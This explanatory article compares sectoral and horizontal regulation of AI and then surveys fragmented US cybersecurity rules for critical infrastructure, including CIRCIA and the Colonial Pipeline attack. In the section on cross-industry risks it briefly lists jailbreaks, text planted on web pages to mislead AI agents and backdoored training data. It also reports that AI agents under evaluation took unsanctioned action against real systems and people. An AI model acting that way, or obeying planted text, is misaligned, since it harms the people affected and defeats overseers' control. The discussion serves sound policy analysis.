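# Sectoral and horizontal regulation of AI risks that cut across industries

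## What is the difference between sectoral and horizontal regulation?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. Under sectoral regulation, the regulator of one industry makes and enforces the rules for firms in that industry. Under horizontal regulation, the same rules apply across industries to a technology, an activity or a kind of company. Banking supervision is sectoral because the supervisor can license, examine and fine banks but has no power over hospitals. Data protection law, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, is horizontal and applies to both banks and hospitals because both handle personal data.

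Most countries use both sectoral and horizontal regulation, and the debate is over which to rely on more. AI makes this debate more pressing because banks, hospitals and water utilities now buy products that run on the same few AI models. The United States has decades of relevant experience from cybersecurity, where it has protected its vital industries sector by sector even though they all use much the same computers.

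Some writers call the sectoral approach "vertical", but that word can mean something else. In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, used it for rules that each target one application or type of AI. Its example was China, which had written separate regulations for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Those regulations apply to the technology in any industry that uses it, so here they count as horizontal, though narrow. Who makes a rule doesn't determine whether it is sectoral or horizontal either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) sorts legal instruments by subject, and it classes the data protection rules of Dubai's international financial centre as horizontal even though the centre exists for finance.

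### General-purpose models and the chain behind a product

Before ChatGPT, most of the AI that regulators dealt with did one job. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such a system. They choose a task, collect examples with known answers, such as past loans and whether each was repaid, and train a model to reproduce those answers. Developers of a general-purpose model start without a specific task. They hide words in an enormous body of text and train the model to fill the gaps. To do that well, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which it can then use to draft contracts, write code or sort job applications. Because a general-purpose model can do many different tasks, companies build it into products in many industries.

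The developer is the company that trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. The deployer is the organization that uses an AI system in its own operations. Other firms usually stand between them. Some fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on a narrower set of data, and others build it into an application. For example, a water utility that buys maintenance software with an AI assistant inside is a deployer. The software vendor has adapted a model that it rents from a developer. The developer has probably never heard of the utility, and the utility may not know whose model it is running.

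This distance causes legal problems, Wang and colleagues explain, because liability usually depends on whether a firm could foresee the harm. A firm that built a hiring tool could, because it knew what the tool was for and often worked alongside the customer. Telephone makers can't foresee the crimes that people plan by phone, so courts don't hold them liable. Under American product law, suppliers of components answer mainly for defects in their own part, but this doctrine depends on courts being able to tell the part from the finished product, which is harder when fine-tuning has changed the part itself. Wang and colleagues still don't excuse developers, because there are few of them and they keep control over core components of the systems they release. Schwab and colleagues add as a further reason that training fixes what a model can do, every product built on it inherits those capabilities,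 and no single application reveals them.

### Three separate choices

Whether a rule is sectoral or horizontal is a separate choice from whether it is binding or voluntary, and from what it attaches to, meaning the thing whose features determine whether the rule applies. A rule can attach to a use (deciding who gets a loan), a model (any model trained with more than a set amount of computing) or a company (any firm that spends more than a set sum on AI research). People often confuse these choices by using "sectoral" as if it meant light-touch and "horizontal" as if it meant a strict law on AI companies.

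Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that even long-established sectoral regulation varies in whether it targets products or companies. American drug law regulates the product. Each drug needs its own approval, and a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes dangerous because of something the firm does later. Much of banking law regulates the company, since a lapse in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky.

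Colorado's new AI law is horizontal and binding, and it regulates a particular use of AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers "consequential decisions" about people in seven fields, including jobs, housing, insurance and health care, and the state attorney general enforces it in all seven. Deployers must tell people that an automated tool is helping to decide their case and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review to anyone who gets an unfavorable result. The duties start on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

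Other rules and proposals combine the choices differently:

| Rule or proposal | Scope | Force | Attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Sectoral | Binding | A product |
| Much of US bank regulation | Sectoral | Binding | A company |
| Korea's AI guidelines for financial firms | Sectoral | Voluntary in form | Uses inside supervised firms |
| Parts of Singapore's health-sector AI guidance | Sectoral | Voluntary | A model |
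| Colorado's 2026 law | Horizontal | Binding | A use |
| AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Horizontal | Voluntary | AI systems of any kind |
| California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 | Horizontal | Binding | A model |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal for firms spending over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research | Horizontal | Binding | A company |

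The distinction between binding and voluntary is the least clear of the three. Schwab and colleagues found five AI instruments for financial services in the countries they studied, none of which creates a statutory duty, but coded 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable in practice. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect the supervisor to raise it at their next meeting, and the supervisor already has the powers to put pressure on the bank. The same document from a ministry that licenses no firms would have much less effect.

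For the same reason, the label "sectoral" is a poor guide to how strict the American approach is. *A question of style?* (Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, 2026) describes a federal government that relies on non-binding, sector-specific guidelines while the states actively pass binding rules.

### Uses, models or companies

Wang and colleagues argue that rules should be based on how AI is used and what consequences it has. Tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise the same concerns about fairness and explanation, and one rule can address them all. A general-purpose model might write a children's story, draft a legal brief or debug software, and each use raises different concerns. These uses share the model's technical features, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, and a rule aimed at the model can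 target little else. Such a rule ends up broad in scope and shallow in substance.

Testing poses a similar problem. A developer can check a credit model against loans with known outcomes, but a general-purpose model has no single right answer to check against, and its behavior changes once a vendor fine-tunes it and releases it to users.

Rules tied to a technique also encourage companies to avoid them by switching techniques. When EU law singled out crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that change plant genes at random. These methods produced comparable results, with possibly greater risks.

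Wang and colleagues allow rules on the technology itself as a last resort, when rules on uses would be impractical, the harm is severe and plausibly traceable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. Their main candidate for such rules is catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons. They also suggest that lawmakers might require image generators to have filters against fake sexual images of real people.

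Ball and Ramakrishnan share the doubts about technical thresholds. SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and was almost certainly below the threshold. But they also distrust rules on uses. Some of the worst risks, such as a model that deceives people, develop during training and are hard for a user to detect. Rules on uses also apply to far more people. On their reading, a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before posting a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the post. They therefore prefer rules that apply to the few companies spending more than some large sum on AI research.

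The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they address different harms: one is about banks unfairly rejecting applicants, and the other is about sabotage inside an AI company. Neither argument settles whether regulation should be sectoral or horizontal. A rule on uses of AI can come from a banking supervisor or from a legislature, as in Colorado, where the law covers seven fields. Rules on AI developers could be considered sectoral, with AI development as the sector, but here they count as horizontal because developers' products are used in every other industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds another possible criterion, the number of a model's commercial users, which would identify the models that much of the economy depends on.

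### Risks that cross industries

A cross-cutting risk arises in several industries, or outside any regulated industry. It helps to distinguish three kinds, because sector regulators face a different obstacle with each.

A flaw in one model can appear in many industries at the same time. Ball and Ramakrishnan give several ways this could happen. Users might find a trick that defeats the model's safeguards, an attacker might plant text on a web page that misleads AI agents reading it, or someone might have slipped material into the training data that makes the model misbehave when it receives a certain signal. Any of these could make systems across the economy fail together, which engineers call correlated failure. Each sector regulator would see trouble at the firms it supervises, but the cause would lie with a developer it doesn't supervise, and it might not learn that the cause was shared.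 In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, every duty to report AI incidents requires one actor to report on what it controls, and no rule creates a body to combine the reports.

Sector regulators don't supervise everyone who can misuse a model. Wang and colleagues mention cloned voices in fraudulent phone calls, fake sexual images and, more speculatively, help with biological weapons. A fraudster has no license for a regulator to revoke. Much of this conduct is already illegal, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, but criminal law is mostly enforced after the harm is done.

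Harm can also arise inside the developer, before it sells anything to another industry. A thief might steal a valuable algorithm, an insider might sabotage the company's safety systems, or the company might use a powerful model to trade on the financial markets for its own profit. A securities regulator could police the trading but not the rest of what the developer does with the model. Similar incidents have already happened during testing. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and two developers each published accounts of AI agents under evaluation taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs.

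### The case for each approach

The usual argument for sectoral regulation starts with the expertise of existing regulators. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress not create any new federal rulemaking body for AI and instead rely on "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and industry-led standards. Existing regulators also have powers they can use now. The financial guidance described above took effect without new legislation because the supervisors already knew their firms and had the authority.

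Sector regulators can also fit a rule to its setting. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts equipment failures. The prediction does little by itself, and the danger depends on how operators interpret it, how maintenance schedules change and whether false alarms lead staff to ignore it. Someone who knows the plant can write a useful threshold for these risks that a general AI statute can't provide.

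Sectoral regulation assumes a capable regulator. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) says the success of Britain's regulator-led approach depends on regulators having suitable authority and resources and interpreting the rules consistently. An industry regulator's expertise doesn't help much if the regulator has no power over the problem.

The main promise of horizontal regulation is coverage, since a rule that applies to every industry leaves fewer gaps when a particular regulator is overstretched or doesn't exist. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that attention in the United States is uneven. It compares 684 federal AI documents with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is, and finds that finance and health care get less coverage than national security or public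 administration despite high vulnerability ratings. This is limited support for horizontal rules, because the documents include proposals that never became law and leave out general banking and health law, which may already address many of the same risks.

Horizontal regulation also promises consistency. The same questions about transparency, robustness and accountability come up in every industry, and the Carnegie Endowment warned that agencies answering them separately would duplicate work and leave businesses with an expensive patchwork of rules. The US government once leaned towards a common core of requirements. In its AI Accountability Policy Report of March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, recommended a horizontal capacity in government to develop baseline requirements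 and support the other agencies. The NTIA left open whether that capacity should sit in existing agencies or a new body, so its advice doesn't flatly contradict the White House's 2026 position, but the emphasis has clearly moved away from a common core.

The strongest argument for horizontal rules is that they can reach AI developers. Of the 97 sectoral provisions that Schwab and colleagues recorded, 25 apply to companies that provide AI. Only four of those 25 cover evaluation of a general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. The enforceable sectoral rules apply to systems already running inside supervised organizations.

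A horizontal rule may still not reach the developer, however, depending on what it regulates. Colorado's law leaves out chatbots that aren't intended or marketed for consequential decisions, provided that their terms of use forbid it. It also leaves out companies that have no actual knowledge that their component is in a decision tool. The developer of the general-purpose model inside a hiring product may therefore owe nothing under a law that covers hiring in every industry. Among the twenty jurisdictions in the mapping, which doesn't include the United States or China, only the EU, through its AI Act, legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

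Preferences for sectoral or horizontal regulation vary with people's roles in policymaking. Trein, Lemke and Varone (2026), in *Generalist and specialist roles of policy actors*, surveyed over 190 organizations and individuals involved in AI policy in France, Germany and Switzerland, in banking, health, social welfare and AI itself. Generalists, who work across several policy fields, such as public interest groups and trade unions, were more likely to favor encompassing regulation. Specialists, such as professional associations and public administrations, leaned towards sectoral rules. The gap was wider on whether the respondent's own field should come under a broader AI framework, and support was markedly lower in fields with many specialists, such as health. Trein and colleagues call the evidence "indicative".

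This finding has two possible explanations. Specialists may know things about hospitals that make a general AI law look clumsy, or they may be protecting their own authority, and a survey of preferences can't show which is true. In the same three countries, Trein and Varone (2026), in *Policy Integration for Realists*, also found that a significant share of respondents thought an integrated approach to AI important, yet most doubted that anyone could enforce a fully integrated framework and judged sectoral policies more realistic. This forecast deserves some weight because it comes from people who work in policymaking, but it concerns what governments can carry out, not whether sectoral rules would be enough.

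## Who regulates the cybersecurity of US critical infrastructure?

No single agency does. US federal policy treats 16 industries as critical infrastructure sectors because losing their systems would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. They range from banks, hospitals and power companies to dams, shopping centers and farms, and each deals with a different set of federal agencies. Private companies own most of the assets, so the government has to persuade or require them to secure their systems.

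### Helping a sector and regulating it

Each sector has a sector risk management agency, a federal department or agency that helps companies in the sector manage their risks. It shares warnings about threats, studies the sector's weak points and supports companies during an incident. The Department of Energy does this for energy, the Treasury for finance and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water. The Department of Homeland Security is the only such agency for eight sectors and shares the role in two more.

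An agency can do all of this without the power to give orders. Companies can ignore the advice it publishes. A regulator can write binding rules, inspect companies and punish violations, but only where Congress has given it the authority. The same agency can move from one role to the other. Before 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) gave pipeline operators voluntary guidelines and didn't track who followed them, according to *Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, TSA began to issue binding orders.

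Often one agency helps a sector with cybersecurity while others regulate it. The Department of Homeland Security helps the communications sector, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote every cybersecurity regulation that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found for that sector. The Treasury helps banks, but most of their rules come from bank supervisors and from market regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In other sectors, one agency does both. The Department of Defense helps its contractors and writes most of their rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both helps and regulates drinking water utilities, but it has much weaker powers over their computers than over the quality of their water.

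Two offices are supposed to connect the sectors. One is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, which is the national coordinator. It publishes security goals that any sector can adopt, collects incident reports and warns other likely victims, but it has little power over private companies. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in November that only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, although some port operators also do so under an older Coast Guard rule.

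The other office belongs to the National Cyber Director, who works in the Executive Office of the President and advises the president on cybersecurity. Federal law makes this office responsible for coordinating efforts to streamline cybersecurity regulation, but it can't overrule a regulator. Many of the rules come from commissions such as the SEC and the FCC, which Congress made partly independent of the White House. GAO asked the office about its coordination plans in September 2025 and again in June 2026 but got no answer.

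### GAO's count of the rules

The best available survey of the rules is GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026). In December 2025, GAO searched the online Code of Federal Regulations, which compiles agencies' permanent rules, for ten words and phrases such as "cyber" and "operational technology security". (Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment, such as pumps and valves.) GAO then read each rule to decide which sector it affected and whether it required companies to report anything to a federal agency.

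GAO found 117 established regulations from 37 agencies, and 80 of them require reports. Many require more than one kind, so these 80 contain at least 125 reporting requirements. GAO sorted the requirements into reports of incidents, of security plans or other technical information, and of completed reviews or audits.

The table sets GAO's figures beside the sector risk management agencies, as the White House assigned them in 2024.

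| Sector | Sector risk management agency | Regulations | Incident reports | Plans or technical information | Reviews or audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Homeland Security and Transportation | 22 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Financial services | Treasury | 19 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Energy | Energy | 19 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Health care and public health | Health and Human Services | 17 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
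| Information technology | Homeland Security | 15 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Communications | Homeland Security | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Defense industrial base | Defense | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Nuclear reactors, materials and waste | Homeland Security | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Food and agriculture | Agriculture, and Health and Human Services | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water and wastewater | EPA | no row | | | |
| Dams | Homeland Security | no row | | | |
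| Chemical | Homeland Security | no row | | | |
| Critical manufacturing | Homeland Security | no row | | | |
| Commercial facilities | Homeland Security | no row | | | |
| Emergency services | Homeland Security | no row | | | |
| Government services and facilities | Homeland Security and General Services Administration | no row | | | |
| Rules covering two sectors | | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Rules covering all sectors | | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
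| Total | | 117 | 48 | 52 | 25 |

Seven of the 16 sectors, including water, have no row in GAO's table, but companies in those sectors may still have cybersecurity duties. GAO searched regulations, so it didn't count duties that Congress wrote directly into statutes, as it did for larger water systems. GAO also left out laws that a regulation merely refers to.

Some rules for these sectors are listed in other sectors' rows. A federal safety rule for hydropower dams is in the energy row, and the Coast Guard rules that can cover a chemical plant with its own dock are in the transportation row. Other rules apply across sectors, such as the SEC's requirement that publicly traded companies disclose how they manage cyber risk, though this doesn't cover a city-owned water department.

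Still, an agency that had written a cybersecurity regulation for water utilities or chemical plants would almost certainly have used the word "cyber" in it, and the search would have found it. A missing row is therefore fair evidence that no federal agency has a cybersecurity regulation designed for that industry, but weaker evidence about the total burden on any one company.

The counts in the other rows are also hard to compare. GAO usually counted each part of the federal code as one regulation, but it listed the security standards for the electricity grid one by one, which raises the energy total. Cybersecurity is only a small part of several of the 117 regulations. GAO used judgment to sort them and says that someone repeating the exercise might not get the same results. So the 19 regulations for energy and eight for communications don't show that energy companies face stricter requirements.

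GAO describes the requirements in the 80 regulations as "potentially duplicative". It looked for rules with the same type of reporting requirement, and there are only three types, so nearly any two rules that require reports are likely to match. Yet a rule about incidents at wireless carriers and a rule about incidents on railroads may never apply to the same company. Counts within a single industry are more useful. In finance, 15 regulations from eight agencies require incident reports. Credit unions and national banks have different supervisors, so no bank faces all 15, but one firm can easily fall under several.

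Sorting rules by sector also hides some of the overlap. The consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) points out that only two of the 19 energy rules require incident reports. An energy company may also have to follow TSA's pipeline orders, which GAO counts under transportation, and nuclear rules, which have their own row. By this reading, most of an energy company's obligations come from rules for other sectors or for everyone.

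### One pipeline terminal, three regimes

According to the Congressional Research Service, a pipeline facility at a port could fall under overlapping rules from three agencies in the Department of Homeland Security. The Coast Guard regulates the facility because ships use it, TSA because it is a pipeline, and CISA because it is critical infrastructure. CISA's rule, the only horizontal one of the three, comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA).

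| | Coast Guard | TSA | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since July 2025, with some duties phased in by July 2027 | Proposed in November 2024 | Proposed in April 2024 |
| Who is covered | US-flagged vessels, offshore facilities and ports that need a security plan | About 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators | About 316,000 organizations in all 16 sectors |
| What counts as an incident | Substantial loss of covered systems, disclosure of personal data, or possible disruption of critical assets, among others | An event that affects, or is likely to affect, operational systems | Substantial loss of systems, disruption of critical functions, or intrusion into operational technology, among others |
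| Who gets the report | National Response Center | CISA | CISA |
| Deadline | "Without delay" | 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| Other duties | Security plan, training, designated officer | Approved risk management program for higher-risk operators | None |

Suppose all three were in force, and at 9 a.m. on a Monday the staff of such a facility find ransomware has locked their office computers. Engineers can't rule out that it will spread to the pumps. The Coast Guard's rule covers possible disruption, so someone has to contact the National Response Center at once. If the company thinks operational systems are likely to be affected, TSA's proposal gives it until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to tell CISA.

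CISA's rule requires the company to report the attack by Thursday morning, but only if the damage is "substantial", and locked office computers may or may not meet that test. If the company pays the ransom at noon on Wednesday, it must report the payment by noon on Thursday. The staff would be deciding whether one event meets three different definitions while trying to keep fuel moving.

The Congressional Research Service doesn't know how many facilities would fall under all three regimes, two of which were still proposals when it wrote. The overlap is smaller than it looks from the deadlines alone, because two of the reports would go to the same agency and could be nearly identical.

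There is a practical case for some of the differences in reporting rules. The Coast Guard says its reports serve "complementary but distinct operational purposes". An immediate call can help prevent an accident in a harbor, while a fuller report three days later helps analysts see whether the same attacker has hit other companies. But these purposes explain different deadlines better than they explain different definitions of an incident.

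The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of CISA's proposed rule at $1.4 billion over 11 years, or about $4,400 for each covered organization. TSA's proposed rule would cost an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years for 293 operators, or about $7.3 million each. The difference in cost per organization reflects what the rules require. CISA's rule would cover about a thousand times as many organizations but would only make them report incidents, while TSA's would make operators protect their systems better.

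### Attempts to make the rules consistent

Harmonization means keeping different regulators' requirements from duplicating or contradicting each other. CIRCIA was meant to do this as well as to gather more reports. CISA's 2024 proposal would exempt companies from reporting to CISA if they already make a "substantially similar" report to another federal regulator. A bank, for example, could skip the report to CISA if its supervisor already required equivalent information on an equivalent timetable and had a formal agreement to share the reports with CISA.

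Lawmakers and companies complained that CISA had set the standard so high that few existing rules, if any, would qualify. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, urged the agency to be more flexible. CISA would also have to negotiate agreements with other agencies, possibly more than two dozen, since GAO counts 27 with incident-reporting rules. Companies would keep sending duplicate reports until it finished.

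CIRCIA also created a council of agencies to reconcile federal reporting rules. Drawing on the council's work, Homeland Security made eight recommendations in September 2023, including that agencies adopt a model definition of a reportable incident and common deadlines. By May 2026 the department hadn't reported whether it had carried out any of them. Meanwhile, the Coast Guard, which is part of the department, declined to use CIRCIA's definition in the final rule it issued in January 2025.

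In National Security Memorandum 22, signed in April 2024, the White House told the National Cyber Director to coordinate regulatory harmonization and gave Homeland Security a year to write a plan for it. In March 2025 a new administration ordered a review of all critical infrastructure policy, and CISA officials told GAO that work under the memorandum stopped during the review. In June 2026 the review was still unfinished, and the memorandum was no longer on the White House's public website.

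In February 2022 the FCC's chairwoman relaunched a voluntary forum for independent and executive branch regulators. FCC officials told GAO that the forum explored ways to harmonize rules informally and has not been active since late 2024.

In a national cyber strategy published in March 2026, the White House promised to streamline cybersecurity rules and reduce the cost of complying with them. It said implementation plans would follow, but GAO reported that none had appeared by July, which left it unclear what the National Cyber Director or anyone else was supposed to do.

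Agencies have kept adding requirements in the meantime. The FCC expanded its cybersecurity rules for undersea cables in June 2026, adding a standard on incident reporting. According to Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, rules that will require federal contractors handling sensitive but unclassified information to report breaches within 72 hours were close to completion in October.

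### The state of CIRCIA in late 2026

CIRCIA gave CISA until October 2025 to publish a final rule, but CISA missed the deadline. It then aimed for May 2026, but a government shutdown forced it to cancel meetings with industry. It held them in June and moved the target to September. Mascellino reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1. The rule was still pending there on November 10.

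Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Until the government publishes the final text, companies can't tell whether the "substantially similar" exception has become easier to use.

GAO's next report appeared on September 28. It summarizes a three-hour discussion in July among six industry representatives, two each from energy, finance and health care. According to Ampyx Cyber's account, financial representatives described reporting one incident within 72 hours to the credit union regulator, within 24 to 72 hours under the proposed CIRCIA rule, and within four business days under the SEC's rules. Each rule has its own definition of an incident. Energy representatives named eight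 federal regulations that they considered duplicative or conflicting.

Six participants are too few to represent three industries, and GAO doesn't suggest that they do. It chose them from organizations that had already commented on harmonization or on the CIRCIA proposal, which favors those with complaints. In the report, "a few" participants means one or two. The energy participants came from associations of investor-owned utilities and competitive power suppliers, so cooperatives and city-owned utilities were not represented.

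In an earlier GAO discussion, some companies said their security staff spend up to half their time on regulatory compliance. These companies would benefit from lighter rules, so the figure should count more as a sign of a real problem than as a measurement.

Ampyx Cyber also describes a modest success. Electricity companies can use the Department of Energy's incident form to report certain incidents under the grid's security standards, though the two regimes still have different thresholds for when a company must report.

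### Would a stronger coordinator help?

Congress could give the National Cyber Director more power. A Senate bill from May 2025, the Streamlining Federal Cybersecurity Regulations Act, would create a committee of regulators under the director to write baseline requirements and test them with three to five agencies. Supporters say that a mandate from Congress would get independent commissions to take part. But the Congressional Research Service points out that participation in the test would be voluntary, that an agency could consult the committee and still write a different rule, and that the bill would apply only to new rules.

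A tougher version would have Congress set one definition of an incident, one reporting deadline and one agency to receive every report. The main argument for this is security more than reduced paperwork. If the same attacker hits a port, a bank and a hospital, and each reports to its own regulator under its own definition, every agency may miss the pattern.

The case against uniform incident reporting rests on sector-specific expertise, which also favors sectoral regulation in general. Interference with a ship's navigation has little in common with a disruption of stock trading, so a single definition of an incident could be too broad for one industry and too narrow for another. Industry groups also warn that a single store of incident reports would attract hackers. The Congressional Research Service is less worried about this because agencies already hold plenty of sensitive corporate data.

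A more serious difficulty is whether the central agency could do the job. The Congressional Research Service warns that giving CISA more to do without more staff and money could be worse than the present fragmentation. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that the agency was still trying to fill those jobs in September 2026. Without enough people to read the reports, a common reporting system would save companies time but do little to spot attacks.

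A less disruptive option is reciprocity, in which agencies would keep their own rules but accept each other's checks. If the Coast Guard had approved a terminal's security plan and the terminal had passed an audit, TSA wouldn't demand a similar one. The Secretary of Homeland Security could tell the agencies to arrange this without a new law, because all three report to the secretary.

*AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* (Pearl 2026) argues that AI-driven compliance makes it less important than ever to fix the inefficiencies in federal cyber rules. Software that turns one set of facts into several agencies' forms could certainly save staff time, but it can't settle which definition applies when the facts are unclear, as on the Monday morning at the terminal. It also does nothing for sectors that lack rules, and neither does harmonization. Harmonization can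 reconcile 15 incident-reporting rules in finance, but a water utility has no federal cybersecurity regulation of its own to reconcile.

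## What did the Colonial Pipeline attack expose?

Before 2021, pipeline companies, like water utilities today, had no federal cybersecurity regulation specific to their industry. That May, criminals locked Colonial Pipeline's files and demanded payment to unlock them. This ransomware attack led the company to shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline carrying gasoline and other fuels to the East Coast. Within three weeks, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used authority it had held for years to issue its first binding cybersecurity order for pipelines.

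### The attack and the shutdown

The attackers belonged to DarkSide, a criminal group based in Russia. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, told a Senate committee in June 2021 that they had entered through an old remote-access account the company no longer meant to use. The account needed only a password, with no second check such as a phone code. Early on May 7 an employee found a ransom note on the company's office network, and in little more than an hour Colonial had shut down the whole line.

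In her testimony to Congress for GAO, *TSA Is Taking Steps to Enhance Cybersecurity, but Additional Actions Are Needed*, Sherman (2024) reports that the ransomware hit Colonial's business systems and that the company itself halted the pipeline to prevent further damage.

TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024) describes two ways an attack on office computers can stop a pipeline. If the office network connects to the operational technology, which controls the pipeline, the attacker can move from one to the other. Even if the attacker doesn't, staff may rely on the office network for operating instructions and accounting, and be unable to run the pipeline normally without them.

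The shutdown lasted a week, according to TSA. Gasoline ran short across the Southeast, drivers queued at filling stations, and the Department of Transportation declared a regional emergency. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin, which Blount defended as a way to get fuel moving sooner. Colonial restarted the pipeline on May 12, and deliveries took several more days to return to normal. In June the Justice Department announced that it had recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom.

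### Who was responsible for pipeline cybersecurity?

Several federal agencies had some responsibility for pipelines, but none of them required companies to secure their computers. TSA was in charge of security. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, wrote the safety rules. The Department of Energy led on energy, but the government treated pipelines as part of the transportation sector for security purposes. Electricity companies already had binding cybersecurity standards, but these covered only the grid. TSA notes that a small number of companies run both power and pipeline businesses. Before 2021, such a company had to meet federal cybersecurity standards for its power business but not for its pipelines.

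TSA's role in pipeline security grew out of voluntary guidance. The Department of Transportation issued a security circular for pipelines in 2002, and TSA, which Congress created after the September 2001 attacks, reviewed whether companies were following it. In 2007 Congress told the government to inspect the most critical facilities of the 100 most critical pipeline operators. The same law authorized binding regulations with penalties, after consultation with the Department of Transportation.

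TSA rewrote the guidelines in 2010 and 2011 and again in 2018, when it added a section on cybersecurity, but it didn't regulate. It said in 2024 that it hadn't judged regulation necessary until then. But the threat wasn't new. TSA's notice cites a government advisory on a Chinese campaign of intrusions into gas pipelines from 2011 to 2013.

TSA reviewed some companies' security, which qualifies the Congressional Research Service's point that it didn't track who followed the guidelines. By late 2024 it had completed about 260 reviews of companies' security programs since 2003 and about 800 reviews of critical facilities since 2009. The program reviews covered roughly a dozen companies a year, in an industry with about 2,105 pipeline systems and facilities. TSA would have learned a good deal about the companies it visited, but not how closely the whole industry followed the guidelines, and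 it couldn't punish a company for ignoring a voluntary guideline.

TSA also didn't have enough qualified cybersecurity staff, according to an assessment it finished in May 2021, the month of the attack. More than a third of its job descriptions were in the wrong category for the work involved. GAO had found in December 2018 that TSA had no plan setting out how many staff its pipeline security branch needed or what cybersecurity skills they should have. It later made creating one a priority recommendation to the Department of Homeland Security.

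The government's plan for recovering from a pipeline incident was 11 years old when Colonial shut down. It dated from March 2010, and when GAO examined it in June 2019, TSA hadn't updated it to deal with cyberattacks. Under the plan, TSA coordinated information and the pipeline safety agency worked with the company to restore service. In November 2024 TSA was still revising the plan and expected to finish by the end of July 2025.

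Given these findings, it is less clear that TSA should simply have regulated sooner. It had the legal authority, but in 2018 it might not have had the staff to write a good cybersecurity rule or check whether companies were following it.

### Emergency orders

A security directive is a binding order that TSA can issue without first asking for public comment when its administrator decides that protecting transportation security requires immediate action. It lapses after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board, a group of seven officials from across the government, ratifies it.

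TSA issued its first pipeline directive on May 27, 2021. It covered only companies that TSA had notified that their pipelines were critical. They had to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and report incidents to CISA within 12 hours, which TSA later extended to 24. They also had to compare their practices with TSA's existing voluntary guidelines and identify how they would fix any gaps.

In July TSA added a more demanding directive, which required companies to take specific measures against ransomware and other known threats, prepare a recovery plan, and review the design of their networks (TSA, 2021). CISA advised TSA on the threats and the technical defenses. In December TSA ordered higher-risk railroads and transit systems to appoint coordinators, report incidents, assess their weaknesses, and plan their response.

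The July directive was prescriptive, meaning TSA specified the measures companies had to take. Within a year, TSA concluded that this made it hard for companies to adapt the requirements to their own equipment or adopt newer defenses. In July 2022 it switched to performance-based requirements, under which TSA sets the result and each company chooses how to reach it. For example, a prescriptive order might give every company the same number of days to install a software fix. Under the performance-based version, a company has to install fixes in good time, using a method that prioritizes the riskiest flaws.

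There are four main results to achieve:

- The pipeline's operational technology can keep running safely if attackers get into the office network, and the other way round.
- Unauthorized people can't get into critical systems.
- The company continuously monitors those systems and can detect threats.
- The company fixes known software flaws promptly, according to risk.

Each company describes its measures in a plan that TSA has to approve. The company must also practice its response to an attack every year, test its defenses and report the results to TSA.

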